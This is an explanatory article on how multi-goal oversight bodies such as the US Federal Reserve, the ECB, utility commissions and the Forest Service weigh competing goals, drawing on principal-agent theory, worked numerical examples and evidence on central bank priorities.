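# How oversight bodies with many goals trade them off in practice

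## What does it mean for an oversight body to have several goals?

A government that sets up a body to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) may make it responsible for public safety, revenue and competition between companies, and it is unclear whether safety would lose out to the other goals. US legislators already want both to regulate the AI industry and to help it grow. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in Congress with one aim or the other. Most of the evidence on how oversight bodies trade off their goals comes from older ones that have had several goals for decades, such as central banks, utility commissions and land agencies.

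A mandate is the set of goals and duties that a law or a government gives to a public body. A multi-goal body is one whose mandate holds two or more goals that can conflict. Its overseer is the legislature, president or minister who sets the goals and judges the work. Economists call the overseer a "principal" and the body its "agent". *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) describes a principal as a party that hands a task to someone else, usually because it lacks the time, expertise or other resources to do it. Real agencies answer to several overseers at once. A US agency works for Congress, the president and, less directly, the public, though Biber treats Congress as the main overseer to keep the analysis manageable. Crowding out happens when one goal loses staff, money or attention because the same body pursues another.

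Government agencies normally have conflicting goals. Biber's example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also get good ones to patients quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration must encourage air travel and keep it safe. Congress also requires every federal agency to do certain things, such as weigh environmental effects and cut paperwork. The number of goals an agency has depends partly on how one describes them. Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out in *Structuring Regulators* that a regulator weighing costs against benefits can be described as having two goals or as having the single goal of making efficient rules. The number of goals is therefore less informative than how the law ranks them and how badly they conflict.

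### How laws combine goals

The US Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, has the best-known mandate with goals of equal rank. Congress gave it three goals, listed in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*: "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". According to Federal Reserve History's *Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977*, the bank concentrates on employment and prices because long-term rates stay low only in a stable economy. Its mandate is therefore called a dual mandate, meaning one with two goals of equal legal rank. The text lists the goals without ranking them, so their equality is an interpretation.

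Other lawmakers rank the goals. In the treaty text published by the European Union (2016), price stability is the "primary objective" of the European central banks, and other economic aims count only "without prejudice to" it. A ranking establishes which goal gives way, but the oversight body must still decide how far it can pursue the lower goal before doing harm. Biber reads the US National Park Service's founding law as requiring it to put conservation above visitors' enjoyment, but the Service still has to decide how much tourism development a park can take.

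Under the *Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960* (U.S. Congress, 1960), the US Forest Service manages the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife, in the combination that "will best meet the needs of the American people". Congress added that this need not be the combination with the greatest dollar return. It asked for "due consideration" of each resource's relative value but did not say how much weight each should get.

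Utility law tends to rest on a broad standard. Under California's *Public Utilities Code section 451*, every charge must be "just and reasonable", and each utility must provide the service needed for the "safety, health, comfort, and convenience" of customers, employees and the public. Those same charges usually fund safer power lines, so the regulator weighs price against safety each time it decides what is reasonable.

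British lawmakers often add a goal in a weaker form. *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the example of the Financial Conduct Authority. This regulator of financial firms has a secondary objective of international competitiveness and growth alongside its primary duties. A duty to "have regard" to something is weaker still. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 obliges regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". They must consider growth but need not achieve it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Growth Duty* sets this duty alongside the protections that regulators already deliver. In May 2024 the government extended the duty to the regulators of communications, energy and water.

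Michael Gibbons, a former chair of the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, told the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Who watches the watchdogs?* that "have regard" duties are "not really a clear objective". The Competition and Markets Authority's mandate is easier to follow because it has a single statutory duty, to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Under any of these arrangements, a body can rank its goals differently in practice than the law does. Research on agencies therefore calls a goal "secondary" if the body treats it as less important in practice, whatever its legal rank.

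### How the goals relate to one another

Some goals help each other, and others conflict. Biber, drawing on economic theory, calls two tasks complements when effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when it makes the other harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026), unemployment is too high and inflation too low in a typical recession, and the Federal Reserve can ease both problems by cutting interest rates. But when inflation and unemployment are both high, a single interest rate cannot bring both down. The relation between two goals can therefore change even when the law does not.

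Goals that do not contradict each other may still compete for the same staff and money. Britain's former Financial Services Authority had to keep banks from lending recklessly and also protect consumers from unfair selling. Under pressure from politicians and the press, it put substantial resources into overseeing how banks treated customers and neglected the banks' risk-taking. Sharon Gilad, whose research Carrigan and Poole summarize, compared the authority with Israel's bank supervisor, which resisted similar pressure, and concluded that this shift left Britain more exposed to the financial crisis. That conclusion rests on only two countries, whose banks differed in other ways, but the shift of resources is clear enough.

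Sometimes two goals demand opposite decisions about the same company or product. Waiting for more data on a drug serves safety but delays access for patients who need it now. The National Audit Office gives the example of mortgage rules, where looser standards would let more people buy a home but would also lead to more repossessions. A body that must both help an industry and police it faces a support-and-restrain conflict. Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?* that Japan's nuclear safety agency faced this conflict before the 2011 Fukushima disaster because it sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. A bigger budget can relieve a shortage of inspectors, but it doesn't help a regulator that must either let a plant run or shut it down.

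Carrigan distinguishes goals from the tasks that serve them, which earlier research on conflicting goals had mostly failed to do. Goals can conflict even when the tasks support each other. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, defenders of the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks argued that close contact with banks gave it data for setting interest rates. Critics at the time saw a conflict of interest, because the Federal Reserve might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as their supervisor. Both arguments could be right, in which case giving the two roles to separate bodies would remove the temptation but might deprive the one setting interest rates of useful data.

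### Why legislatures combine goals

Legislatures delegate to save time and draw on expertise, which are also reasons to give new work to a body that already knows the industry. Carrigan and Poole expect that combining missions lets staff share information across them, avoids duplicated work, and reduces disputes over jurisdiction between agencies. These gains can disappear if managers separate the missions to avoid confusing staff. A legislature is more likely to give a body several goals when it organizes the body around an industry rather than a single problem. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission deals only with hazardous products, while the Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board leases government property to oil and gas companies and regulates what they do there.

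Other combinations of goals build up gradually. Congress created the US Social Security Administration to pay benefits and later gave it the job of judging disability claims, which made employees much more adversarial toward the people they served. In Britain, the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the House of Lords inquiry that ministers tend to add objectives, including growth, competitiveness, consumer protection and net zero carbon emissions. As a result, according to Reuters' summary of the inquiry's findings, some of Britain's 90 regulators have too many duties and no clear sense of priority.

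Legislators also have political reasons for leaving goals unranked. A bill that names both timber and wildlife can attract supporters of each, but the agency then has to weigh one goal against the other. Carrigan and Poole describe agency design as a complicated political process among people with divergent agendas, who may care little how the policy will work in practice. Several witnesses to the House of Lords inquiry objected to leaving regulators to make these choices. Charles Randell, a former chair of the Financial Conduct Authority, said that regulators "do not have the democratic legitimacy" to settle questions such as the exclusion of some consumers from services. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, thought that "cherry-picking is inevitable" when a regulator has many objectives.

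When a body's goals are unranked, its staff are unsure which comes first, a problem known as goal ambiguity. The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to find and remove illegal immigrants and also ease the entry of foreign farm workers, and research that Carrigan and Poole cite linked such conflicts to low morale. Carrigan argues that one agency sometimes still handles conflicting goals better than two would, because the tasks depend on each other. He also describes a cycle in which governments create combined regulators, break them up and later create them again.

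### How to tell which goal comes first in practice

Outsiders have to infer an oversight body's real priorities from its conduct. Its decisions are the most direct evidence, especially when its goals conflict and it cannot serve both. But even those decisions reflect forecasts as well as preferences. The Federal Reserve did not tighten monetary policy until March 2022, when inflation was around 7 percent and unemployment was 3.7 percent. The Congressional Research Service thinks a forecasting error is a more likely explanation for the delay than a choice of jobs over prices. Unemployment had already fallen below 5 percent in September 2021, so concern for jobs should soon have stopped being a reason to wait. In June 2021, however, the Fed's leaders were projecting inflation of 1.6 to 2.5 percent for 2022, and the actual figure was 6.6 percent. Leaders who cared only about prices could also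 have waited if they had relied on that forecast.

A series of decisions may also reflect one official's priorities rather than the institution's. In 1981, President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, a lawyer sympathetic to business, as general counsel of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. The commission began to bring fewer lawsuits almost immediately. Carrigan and Poole report that the number rose again just as abruptly after Connolly left.

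An oversight body's budget shows what those who fund it are willing to pay for, which may differ from what the body itself would choose. Some scholars argue that Congress and successive presidents have left the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, too short of money to do its work well. A small enforcement budget would therefore be poor evidence that the commission gives enforcement low priority.

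People can also draw the wrong conclusion from where an agency's money comes from. The Minerals Management Service, the US regulator of offshore drilling, collected industry fees from leases that were not producing oil or gas, as Carrigan and Poole point out. It would have collected more by refusing companies permission to produce, so this part of its budget gave it a reason to be strict. Yet after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, many commentators blamed these fees for the agency's capture, meaning that it served the industry instead of the public.

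Staff time measures how much effort an agency puts into each goal, but it can be a weak guide to what its leaders value, partly because effort tends to go where the work is easier to define. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US worker-safety agency, has traditionally spent much more time on rules against accidents than on rules against long-term health risks. Carrigan and Poole attribute this to accidents being easier to identify, not to anyone considering them more important. The FDA has given more attention to approving new drugs than to watching those already on sale, partly because it wanted to avoid criticism and keep disputes over controversial drugs from becoming political.

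Published reasons are the easiest sign to find and probably the least reliable. When the National Audit Office surveyed 56 British regulators about the growth duty, 71 percent reported specific actions to carry it out. The auditors did not check those actions, and the responsible department could not, because it had no definitive list of the regulators under the duty and did not require them to report. Only 18 regulators answered its voluntary request in 2024. Regulators can also present old work as new promises. Sixteen key regulators made 60 pledges under the government's 2025 plan for growth, but they had announced about half of them, or had them in place, before the plan appeared.

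A body's reasons are more useful when they explain how much of one goal it would give up for another. The Financial Conduct Authority has written a framework that relates its work on competitiveness and growth to its primary duties. Ofgem, the energy regulator, was still developing one when the National Audit Office reported in January 2026. The government departments above them were not yet as explicit. They wanted regulators to take more risk, but the two ministries in charge of the plan had not asked the departments to state how much.

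## Why would an honest agency neglect one of its goals?

An agency can neglect one of its goals even when its officials work hard, obey the law and take no favours from industry. Economists attribute this to how overseers reward work. Officials care about praise, promotion and their agency's budget, and an overseer can reward only the results it can see. If one goal produces results that are easy to count and another does not, officials tend to put their effort into the first.

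### How measurement draws effort away from a goal

The economic model behind this argument comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In it, an employer gives a worker several tasks, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each. The employer cannot see effort, only imperfect measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward for measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more would only just make up for the added burden.

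Suppose a worker finds an hour on either of two tasks equally hard, and the employer can measure only one of them. Even a small reward for the measured task gives the worker reason to spend every hour on it, because the other task earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not cover.

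The employer's best response may be a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly and, if neither task is rewarded, will divide that work as the employer asks. They apply the idea to home remodelling, where a late finish is easy to see but care over details is not. If the job is worthless without that care, a bonus for finishing on time does more harm than good.

Most tasks compete less completely than this. For two tasks, one measured without error and the other not measured at all, the best reward for the measured task is:

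a = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of adding more to it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the reward should be smaller than the measured task's full value. When effort on one task lowers the cost of adding effort to the other, C₁₂ is negative, and a larger reward is best because it increases effort on both.

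This advice to employers implies that a well-informed overseer would avoid much of the neglect by keeping rewards weak. An employer and a worker who wanted exactly the same thing would need no rewards. Biber argues that neglect persists in government because an overseer can rarely be sure that an agency shares its goals. The overseer therefore monitors and rewards the agency as a precaution, and these rewards can distort the agency's work even if it does share the overseer's goals.

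Government rewards are also less precisely targeted than private ones. Congress can cut a budget, narrow an agency's powers or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can block its rules or dismiss political appointees. These measures take up politicians' time, which delegation was meant to save. Agency heads can sometimes target rewards more precisely. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) models a head who uses part of the budget to reward staff for taking up cases.

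### Careers and missions

Where bonuses are small, officials have more reason to think about their next job. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) explains how this can lead an official to focus on one goal. In its model, performance is ability multiplied by effort. Nobody knows the official's ability, so future employers infer it from results. If they expect the official to work on a task, good results suggest talent, which gives the official a reason to work on it. If they expect no effort on it, they learn nothing from the results, and the official has no reason to try. Both expectations can be self-fulfilling, so an official may work on one goal and neglect another because that is what employers expect.

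A US Justice Department lawyer whose superiors count successful cases gains little from choosing cases that make economic sense. A defence official whose reputation depends on starting programmes and keeping them going has little reason to watch their cost. In both of Tirole's examples, the neglected goal may matter as much to the public as the rewarded one.

Dividing effort between two goals can hurt an official's career. Suppose an official with little talent would fail at both goals however they spent their time. One clear success would then prove talent and a second would add nothing, so the safest course is to concentrate on one goal. Dividing effort helps the official's career only if people see success at both goals as the sign of talent. Even then, in one of Tirole's examples, an official with a slight private preference for one goal puts all their effort into it.

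*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) concludes that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders do not know which mission an agency is really pursuing. Tirole explains that observers who are unsure what an official was trying to do give less credit for success and less blame for failure. An agency with many goals may therefore put in less effort overall, as well as neglecting one goal. The paper also finds that such agencies receive less autonomy, and that a shared profession can give staff a sense of mission.

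The political scientist James Q. Wilson had described similar behaviour in *Bureaucracy* (1989). In a passage that Tirole quotes, Wilson wrote that agencies devoted to one mission do other work half-heartedly or not at all. Diplomats, for example, take little interest in embassy security, and narcotics agents play down improper prescriptions by doctors. Wilson also found that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and neglected drug distribution and other organized crime. According to Biber's summary, robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and the other cases carried a risk of scandal and corruption.

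Agencies hold on to a strong mission partly because it is useful. Biber points out that it attracts skilled people who could earn more elsewhere, and that a narrow goal makes their work easier to judge. An agency that has hired from one profession for decades, as the US Forest Service did with foresters, may also be slow to take up a goal that its staff never trained for.

### Which goals are most at risk

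Biber combines these arguments to predict that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. A goal that is hard to measure may still do well if work on other goals advances it, and agencies can keep pursuing a conflicting goal if its results are easy to see.

An agency could protect a vulnerable goal by finding a better way to measure it. Some goals, like the beauty of a landscape, are hard to measure because they depend on judgement. Others cost too much to monitor. Biber cites a researcher's estimate from the mid-1980s that tracking yearly changes in the population of one major bird species in a single national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. And an agency with a strong mission may not look for a measure that would draw attention to its other goals.

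In an example with invented numbers, an agency has 1,000 staff-days a year to divide between licences and safety reviews. Each licence or review takes 10 days, so the agency can complete 100 a year. A licence is worth 1 unit to the public. A review is worth 2 units, because it cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do 2,000 units of harm by 0.1 percentage points. The public would gain 100 units a year if the agency did only licences and 200 if it did only reviews.

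The agency's head gains 1 unit of credit for each licence and would personally lose 300 units in an accident, through disgrace or dismissal. A review is worth 0.1 percent of 300, or 0.3 units, to the head, so the agency spends all its time on licences. The head does care about accidents, but would bear only 15 percent of the public's loss from one, while getting full credit for every licence. Tripling the personal loss to 900 would not change the head's choice, because the head switches to reviews only when that loss exceeds 1,000. With the loss still at 300, an overseer could bring about the same switch by cutting the credit for a licence below 0.3 units, which is the weak reward that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

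The overseer may not notice that anything is wrong. Suppose the chance of an accident is 12 percent a year without reviews and 2 percent with 100 reviews. An agency that did no reviews would still avoid an accident in 88 percent of years, and would have a 28 percent chance of going ten years without one. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence of good safety work, while licences are easy to count.

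The switch is all-or-nothing because every review in the example is equally useful. If the first ten reviews covered the most dangerous plants, and each cut the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, the head would value them at 1.5 units each and do them. Real agencies are therefore more likely to do some safety work, but too little, than to do none.

### Other explanations for the same neglect

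Many licences and few safety reviews could also be a sign of capture. Tirole and the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont traced the risk of capture to officials knowing more than their overseers. An official can help an interest group by withholding a finding, so a group has more influence when hiding information helps it. Environmentalists who oppose a polluting project, for example, benefit if an agency hides evidence that the project would be profitable, but not if it hides evidence that a clean-up would be cheap.

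Officials in a captured agency should therefore suppress the safety findings that hurt companies and release the ones that help them. An agency that simply follows its performance measures would collect few safety findings of either kind. It would also neglect safety work that companies welcome or do not mind, which a captured agency would have no reason to avoid. Wilson's example of embassy security is hard to blame on capture, since no industry obviously profits from poorly guarded embassies.

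An agency may also neglect a goal because its political overseers want it to. Biber accepts that Congress, or some part of it, may want an agency to favour one goal, whatever the law says about the others. Such orders tend to show up in budgets, committee reports and instructions from ministers, and the agency's effort should shift soon after the people giving the orders change. Neglect that comes from measurement should last through changes of government until someone finds a better measure. Neglect that comes from an agency's culture may last longer still, until the agency hires different people.

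An agency may also have too few staff to pursue all its goals. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) shows that when attention is scarce, even the best-designed organization closely coordinates only a few tasks, and those tasks perform better than the rest. Some neglect may therefore be sensible. But a staff shortage does not by itself explain why an agency would neglect safety. In the licence example, a short-staffed head who shared the public's values would drop licences first.

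How an agency spends extra money can help distinguish these explanations. If there is still a backlog of licence applications, a head who responds to measured results will put new staff on licences, while one who neglected reviews only because of a staff shortage will put them on reviews. The test fails once the backlog is gone. With only 80 applications a year, even the head in the example would have 200 staff-days left over and would spend them on 20 reviews.

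The clearest evidence for the measurement account would be effort shifting toward a neglected goal after a new measure of it was introduced, while the budget, the leadership and the industry's interests stayed the same. Such isolated changes are rare, and the causes of neglect often overlap. Biber thinks several causes would each have been enough to explain why the Forest Service was slow to gather information on wildlife. Statistical comparisons of many agencies can help, but they face the same difficulty.

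### When safety should win

The same reasoning leads to the opposite prediction where accidents are visible and people blame the agency for them. According to Tirole, career concerns motivate an official only if the people who decide the official's future see the result and treat it as evidence of ability, and the official cares about that future. A crash that investigators trace to a missed inspection meets these conditions much better than an illness that appears decades after exposure to a chemical. Safety is therefore not always the goal that is hard to measure. The US worker-safety agency has focused more on accidents than on slow-acting health risks, which fits this pattern.

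Prisons offer some support for the prediction. Tirole cites Wilson's observation that correctional officers focus on controlling inmates rather than on rehabilitation or deterrence. A riot is obvious immediately, and people will blame the staff for it, whereas a former prisoner may reoffend years later, for many reasons.

Even when an accident would be impossible to miss, the head of an agency may leave before anyone assigns blame. If the chance of that is 50 percent in the licence example, the head's expected personal loss falls from 300 to 150 units and the value of a review to the head falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Short terms of office should therefore favour licences, unless blame still harms officials in their next jobs.

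Very strong blame can make an agency too cautious. Suppose the head would lose 3,000 units in an accident, more than the public's loss of 2,000. A weaker review that cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.04 percentage points would be worth 0.8 units to the public, less than a licence, but 1.2 units to the head. The agency would delay useful licences to carry out reviews that were not worth the time. A drug regulator could face a similar temptation, because patients harmed by an approved drug are usually easier to identify than patients who would have benefited from a delayed one.

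### When one body does better than two

If measurable work crowds out other work, one remedy is to give the two kinds of work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. Their model allows any division of tasks, but they acknowledge that some tasks cannot be separated. A factory worker, for example, controls both how quickly goods are made and how well. Similarly, an official who grants a licence may have to judge whether the plant is safe at the same time.

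A combined body can do better than two separate ones if sharing information saves enough work. Suppose that staff who have just licensed a plant can review its safety in 2 days instead of 10, because they already know the design. A review now gives the agency's head 0.15 units of value per staff-day, compared with 0.1 for a licence, so the head will follow every licence with a review, even without pressure from the overseer. In 1,000 staff-days the agency completes 83 of each, worth 249 units to the public. Two separate bodies with 500 staff-days each and no shared files would complete 50 licences and 50 reviews, worth 150 units.

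The result reverses if shared information saves less time. If a review still took 5 days, it would give the head only 0.06 units per day, and the combined body would go back to doing only licences, worth 100 units. Two bodies would then serve the public better, even though they would waste what the licensing staff knew. In this example, the combined body's head chooses to do reviews only if shared information brings each one below 3 days.

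Separation also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (Lee 2016) accepts that an agency is more likely to succeed at a goal close to its central mission, but argues that a government of narrow agencies needs more coordination and duplicates work. Some problems may also get no attention until they cause a crisis if each agency concentrates on its own mission and neglects its other legal duties.

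However, two bodies can produce information that a combined one would not. Tirole argues that officials who each defend a particular interest have a reason to look for evidence in its favour, so decision-makers hear more of the case for and against a policy. A combined body is therefore most useful when its other work also reveals facts about safety, as when licensing staff study a plant's design. A separate safety body has more reason to find such facts when they are likely to be unwelcome and someone has to go looking for them.

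## How do central banks with two goals choose between them?

Central banks offer an unusually clear view of how a public body ranks its goals. The US government publishes inflation and unemployment figures every month, so neither goal should be neglected for lack of data. Economists can also compare each interest rate decision with the forecasts officials had at the time. But many central banks also supervise commercial banks, and the results of that work are much harder to measure.

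The US Federal Reserve pursues employment and stable prices mainly through one tool, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for that rate. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but tends to reduce employment. When Congress wrote both goals into law in 1977, it gave no number for either and did not indicate how much unemployment was worth accepting for lower inflation. The committee announced an inflation target of 2 percent a year only in January 2012, and it has never set a fixed target for employment.

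### The weight on jobs

Economists describe the choice with a loss function, a formula for how far the economy is from where the central bank wants it to be. A simple one for the Fed is:

L = (inflation − 2)² + w × (unemployment − 4)²

L is the loss, which the bank tries to keep small. The 4 is an estimate of the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The weight on jobs is w. If w is 1, missing the unemployment goal by a point is as bad as missing the inflation goal by a point, and if w is 0, the bank ignores jobs. Because the formula squares each miss, a three-point miss is nine times as bad as a one-point miss.

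Suppose inflation is 5 percent, unemployment is 4 percent, and each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point. If the bank lets unemployment rise by x points, the loss is (3 − 0.5x)² + wx². The bank should let unemployment rise until the harm from a little more of it equals the benefit from slightly lower inflation, which happens at:

x = 3 / (0.5 + 2w)

| Weight on jobs (w) | Best rise in unemployment (points) | Inflation afterwards (percent) |
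|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |

A bank that weighted the goals equally would leave most of the excess inflation in place. Any bank that gave jobs some weight would stop before inflation fell to 2 percent, because the last part of the fall would bring little benefit and require the most harmful part of the rise in unemployment. The formula covers a single period, but a real central bank can spread the adjustment over several years.

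### Inferring the weight from interest rates

Officials rarely say how much weight they give to jobs, so economists try to infer it from their decisions. They often start with a reaction function, a formula that links the interest rate to the state of the economy. The best known is the Taylor rule, which Richard Dennis explains in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2002). Under this rule, the Fed raises its rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point of inflation above 2 percent, and by half a point for each percent that output is above its trend. The rule matched the Fed's actual rate reasonably well between 1987 and 1992.

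These numbers are not the weights in the loss function. As Dennis points out, a central bank that cared only about inflation might still raise rates when output was above trend, because a booming economy can push up prices later.

The response also depends on how much inflation falls when a rate rise increases unemployment. If a point of unemployment lowered inflation by only 0.2 points in the example, a bank with a w of 0.25 would accept a rise in unemployment of about 2.1 points instead of 3. An observer who still assumed the old figure of 0.5 would conclude that w was 0.475, nearly twice its true value. Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, note that economists agree very little on the size of such effects. They add that observers can learn little from a bank's decisions when it cannot act on its preferences, as when the Fed's rate was close to zero between 2008 and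 2015.

In *The Policy Preferences of the U.S. Federal Reserve* (2001), Dennis estimated the economy's behaviour and the Fed's goals together, looking for the inflation target and weights that would best explain events from 1982 to 2000. He found a target of 1.4 percent and a weight on output 2.2 times the weight on inflation. A 2004 revision of the paper puts the target at 2.0 percent. Other economists using similar methods, such as Carlo Favero and Riccardo Rovelli, have estimated a weight on output close to zero. Because these estimates differ so much, we can't tell from interest rates alone how much the Fed cared about jobs.

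### Inferring it from what officials say in private

Shapiro and Wilson studied the transcripts of the committee's meetings, which the Fed releases after about five years. For each speaker at each meeting from 2000 to 2011, they subtracted the share of positive words from the share of negative ones, using word lists designed for financial texts. They treated a negative tone as a sign of loss and compared the 1,676 scores with the forecasts that Fed staff prepared for each meeting. The inflation rate at which officials sounded least negative was presumably the rate they wanted.

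The Fed was aiming for inflation of about 1.5 percent, although most outsiders at the time believed its target was 2 percent. Explicit statements in the transcripts support the lower figure. Before 2009, all but one of the statements in favour of a 2 percent target came from a single governor, Frederic Mishkin. The same method applied to public speeches gave a target slightly above 2 percent, so officials may have sounded less worried about inflation in public than in private.

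Surprisingly, the gap between unemployment and its sustainable level had no statistically significant effect on tone, while economic growth and recent stock market returns did. The committee may therefore have cared more about growth and markets than about the employment goal that Congress set. From 1991 to 2008, its formal policy directive listed price stability and output growth but not employment, which fits this reading.

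Officials may instead have watched growth and share prices as early signs of future unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson do not rule this out, but growth still had the stronger effect when they used forecasts for up to a year ahead.

Counting words is a crude way to measure what people want. Research assistants rated the tone of 182 samples by hand, and their scores agreed only moderately with the word counts (rank correlation 0.40). Officials have also known since 1993 that the public would eventually read the transcripts. The inflation estimate is fairly convincing because several separate checks support it, including a Taylor rule that fits the Fed's decisions better with an inflation target of 1.5 percent than with 2 percent. The finding on unemployment is weaker, since failing to detect an effect does not show that officials were indifferent to jobs.

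### Whether two goals make sense

If the Fed did give jobs too little weight, how much did the public lose? Debortoli, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks*, studied the choice of weights in an estimated model of the US economy, of a kind many central banks use. They calculated the best possible policy for households. Then they had the model's central bank minimize a loss function with only two goals, inflation and output, and calculated how much extra consumption households would need to be as well off as under the best policy.

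They measured economic activity by the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy could sustain. Unemployment typically moves about half as much as output, and the loss function squares both, so a weight of 1 on unemployment is equivalent to a weight of 0.25 on the output gap. The table converts their weights to w and applies each to the earlier example.

| Weight on the output gap | Equivalent weight on jobs (w) | Cost to households (percent of consumption) | Best rise in unemployment in the example (points) |
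|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.19 | 0.471 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.140 | 1.2 |
| 1.042 | 4.2 | 0.044 | 0.3 |

The first weight comes from an influential earlier theory that favoured a strong focus on inflation. The second is the equal weighting that Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, used to describe the dual mandate in a 2012 speech. Replacing the first with the second cuts the loss to households by about 70 percent. The third weight did best in the model, but any weight on the output gap between 0.5 and 1.5 did about equally well.

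Part of the benefit comes from wage stability, which neither goal covers. Unstable wages also hurt households in the model, and a central bank that steadies output also steadies wages, up to a point. A second goal can therefore stand in for interests that a short mandate leaves out.

The best weight depends on the model's assumptions. When Debortoli and colleagues dropped the assumption that some firms and workers automatically raise prices and wages in line with past inflation, the best weight on the output gap fell from 1.04 to 0.32, which is still above the equal weighting. They also assumed that a central bank can commit to a policy and that the public will believe it, so their results can't be used to rebut the traditional argument for putting prices first. That argument, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff developed in 1985, is that people may not believe a bank that also cares about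 jobs, and will expect higher inflation from it.

### Whether the law changes behaviour

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a mandate that ranks price stability first. Read strictly, this would mean giving its other goals no weight (w = 0) until inflation was on target. But the treaty contains no number for price stability, and the bank itself defined it in October 1998 as inflation below 2 percent.

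The ECB and the Fed have sometimes behaved as their mandates would suggest. The ECB raised its interest rate twice in 2011, when euro-area inflation was almost 3 percent and unemployment was about 10 percent. The Fed kept its rate near zero that year, when U.S. inflation was similar and unemployment was about 9 percent. In 2022, however, the Fed began raising rates in March, while the ECB waited until July, when euro-area inflation was almost 9 percent. More of Europe's inflation came from energy prices, which a central bank can do little about, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the ECB cared less about prices. Differences between the two economies make it hard to isolate the effect of their mandates.

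New Zealand is a better comparison because its law changed twice. Price stability was its central bank's only goal for interest rates until a Labour-led government added "maximum sustainable employment", with effect from 2019. A National-led government removed the employment goal in December 2023.

Neither change had an obvious effect. While it had the employment goal, the bank began raising rates in October 2021, five months before the Fed. After losing the goal, it kept its rate at 5.5 percent, where it had been since May 2023, and started cutting in August 2024. By November 2025 it had cut the rate to 2.25 percent, although inflation was 3 percent, the top of its target range. Unemployment had reached 5.3 percent. A central bank with no duty to protect jobs may still cut rates when unemployment rises, because a weak economy tends to lower future inflation.

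The New Zealand case is still a weak test, because the wording of the law should matter most when the goals clearly conflict, and neither change came at such a time. In late 2021, unemployment was very low and inflation was rising, so higher rates served both goals. In December 2023, inflation was still above the target range and unemployment was only beginning to climb.

### How the Fed's priority moved

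The Fed's priorities have changed greatly under the same law. Paul Volcker became chair in August 1979, when the statutory mandate was less than two years old, and the Fed then let its interest rate rise to about 20 percent. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982, while consumer price inflation fell from more than 14 percent in 1980 to less than 4 percent. In the loss function, this shift looks like a sharp fall in w.

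The committee's discussions also shifted toward inflation. Kaya, Golub and colleagues counted references to inflation and unemployment in 532 records of its meetings between 1960 and 2010 (*The Federal Reserve's Dual Mandate and the Inflation-Unemployment Tradeoff*). Inflation's share of these references rose with inflation in the 1970s, peaked early in Volcker's term, and stayed high for decades after inflation had fallen.

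Kaya and colleagues found that this emphasis on inflation went along with higher interest rates. After Volcker's arrival, a rise in inflation's share from 50 to 60 percent was associated with a rate about 1.1 percentage points higher in the long run, after allowing for actual inflation and unemployment. They caution that this is a correlation. They suspect that memories of the 1970s kept officials focused on inflation, much as memories of the Great Depression had earlier kept them focused on jobs. Despite this focus, the Fed cut rates to almost zero in the 2008 crisis.

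Economists disagree about whether the Fed of the 1970s cared less about inflation. Clarida, Gali and Gertler found in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (1998) that interest rates became much more sensitive to expected inflation after Volcker took over. According to *Sound Monetary Policy Supports a Healthy Economy* (1998), the NBER's summary of their paper, the Fed had previously let real (inflation-adjusted) short-term rates drift down even as expected inflation rose.

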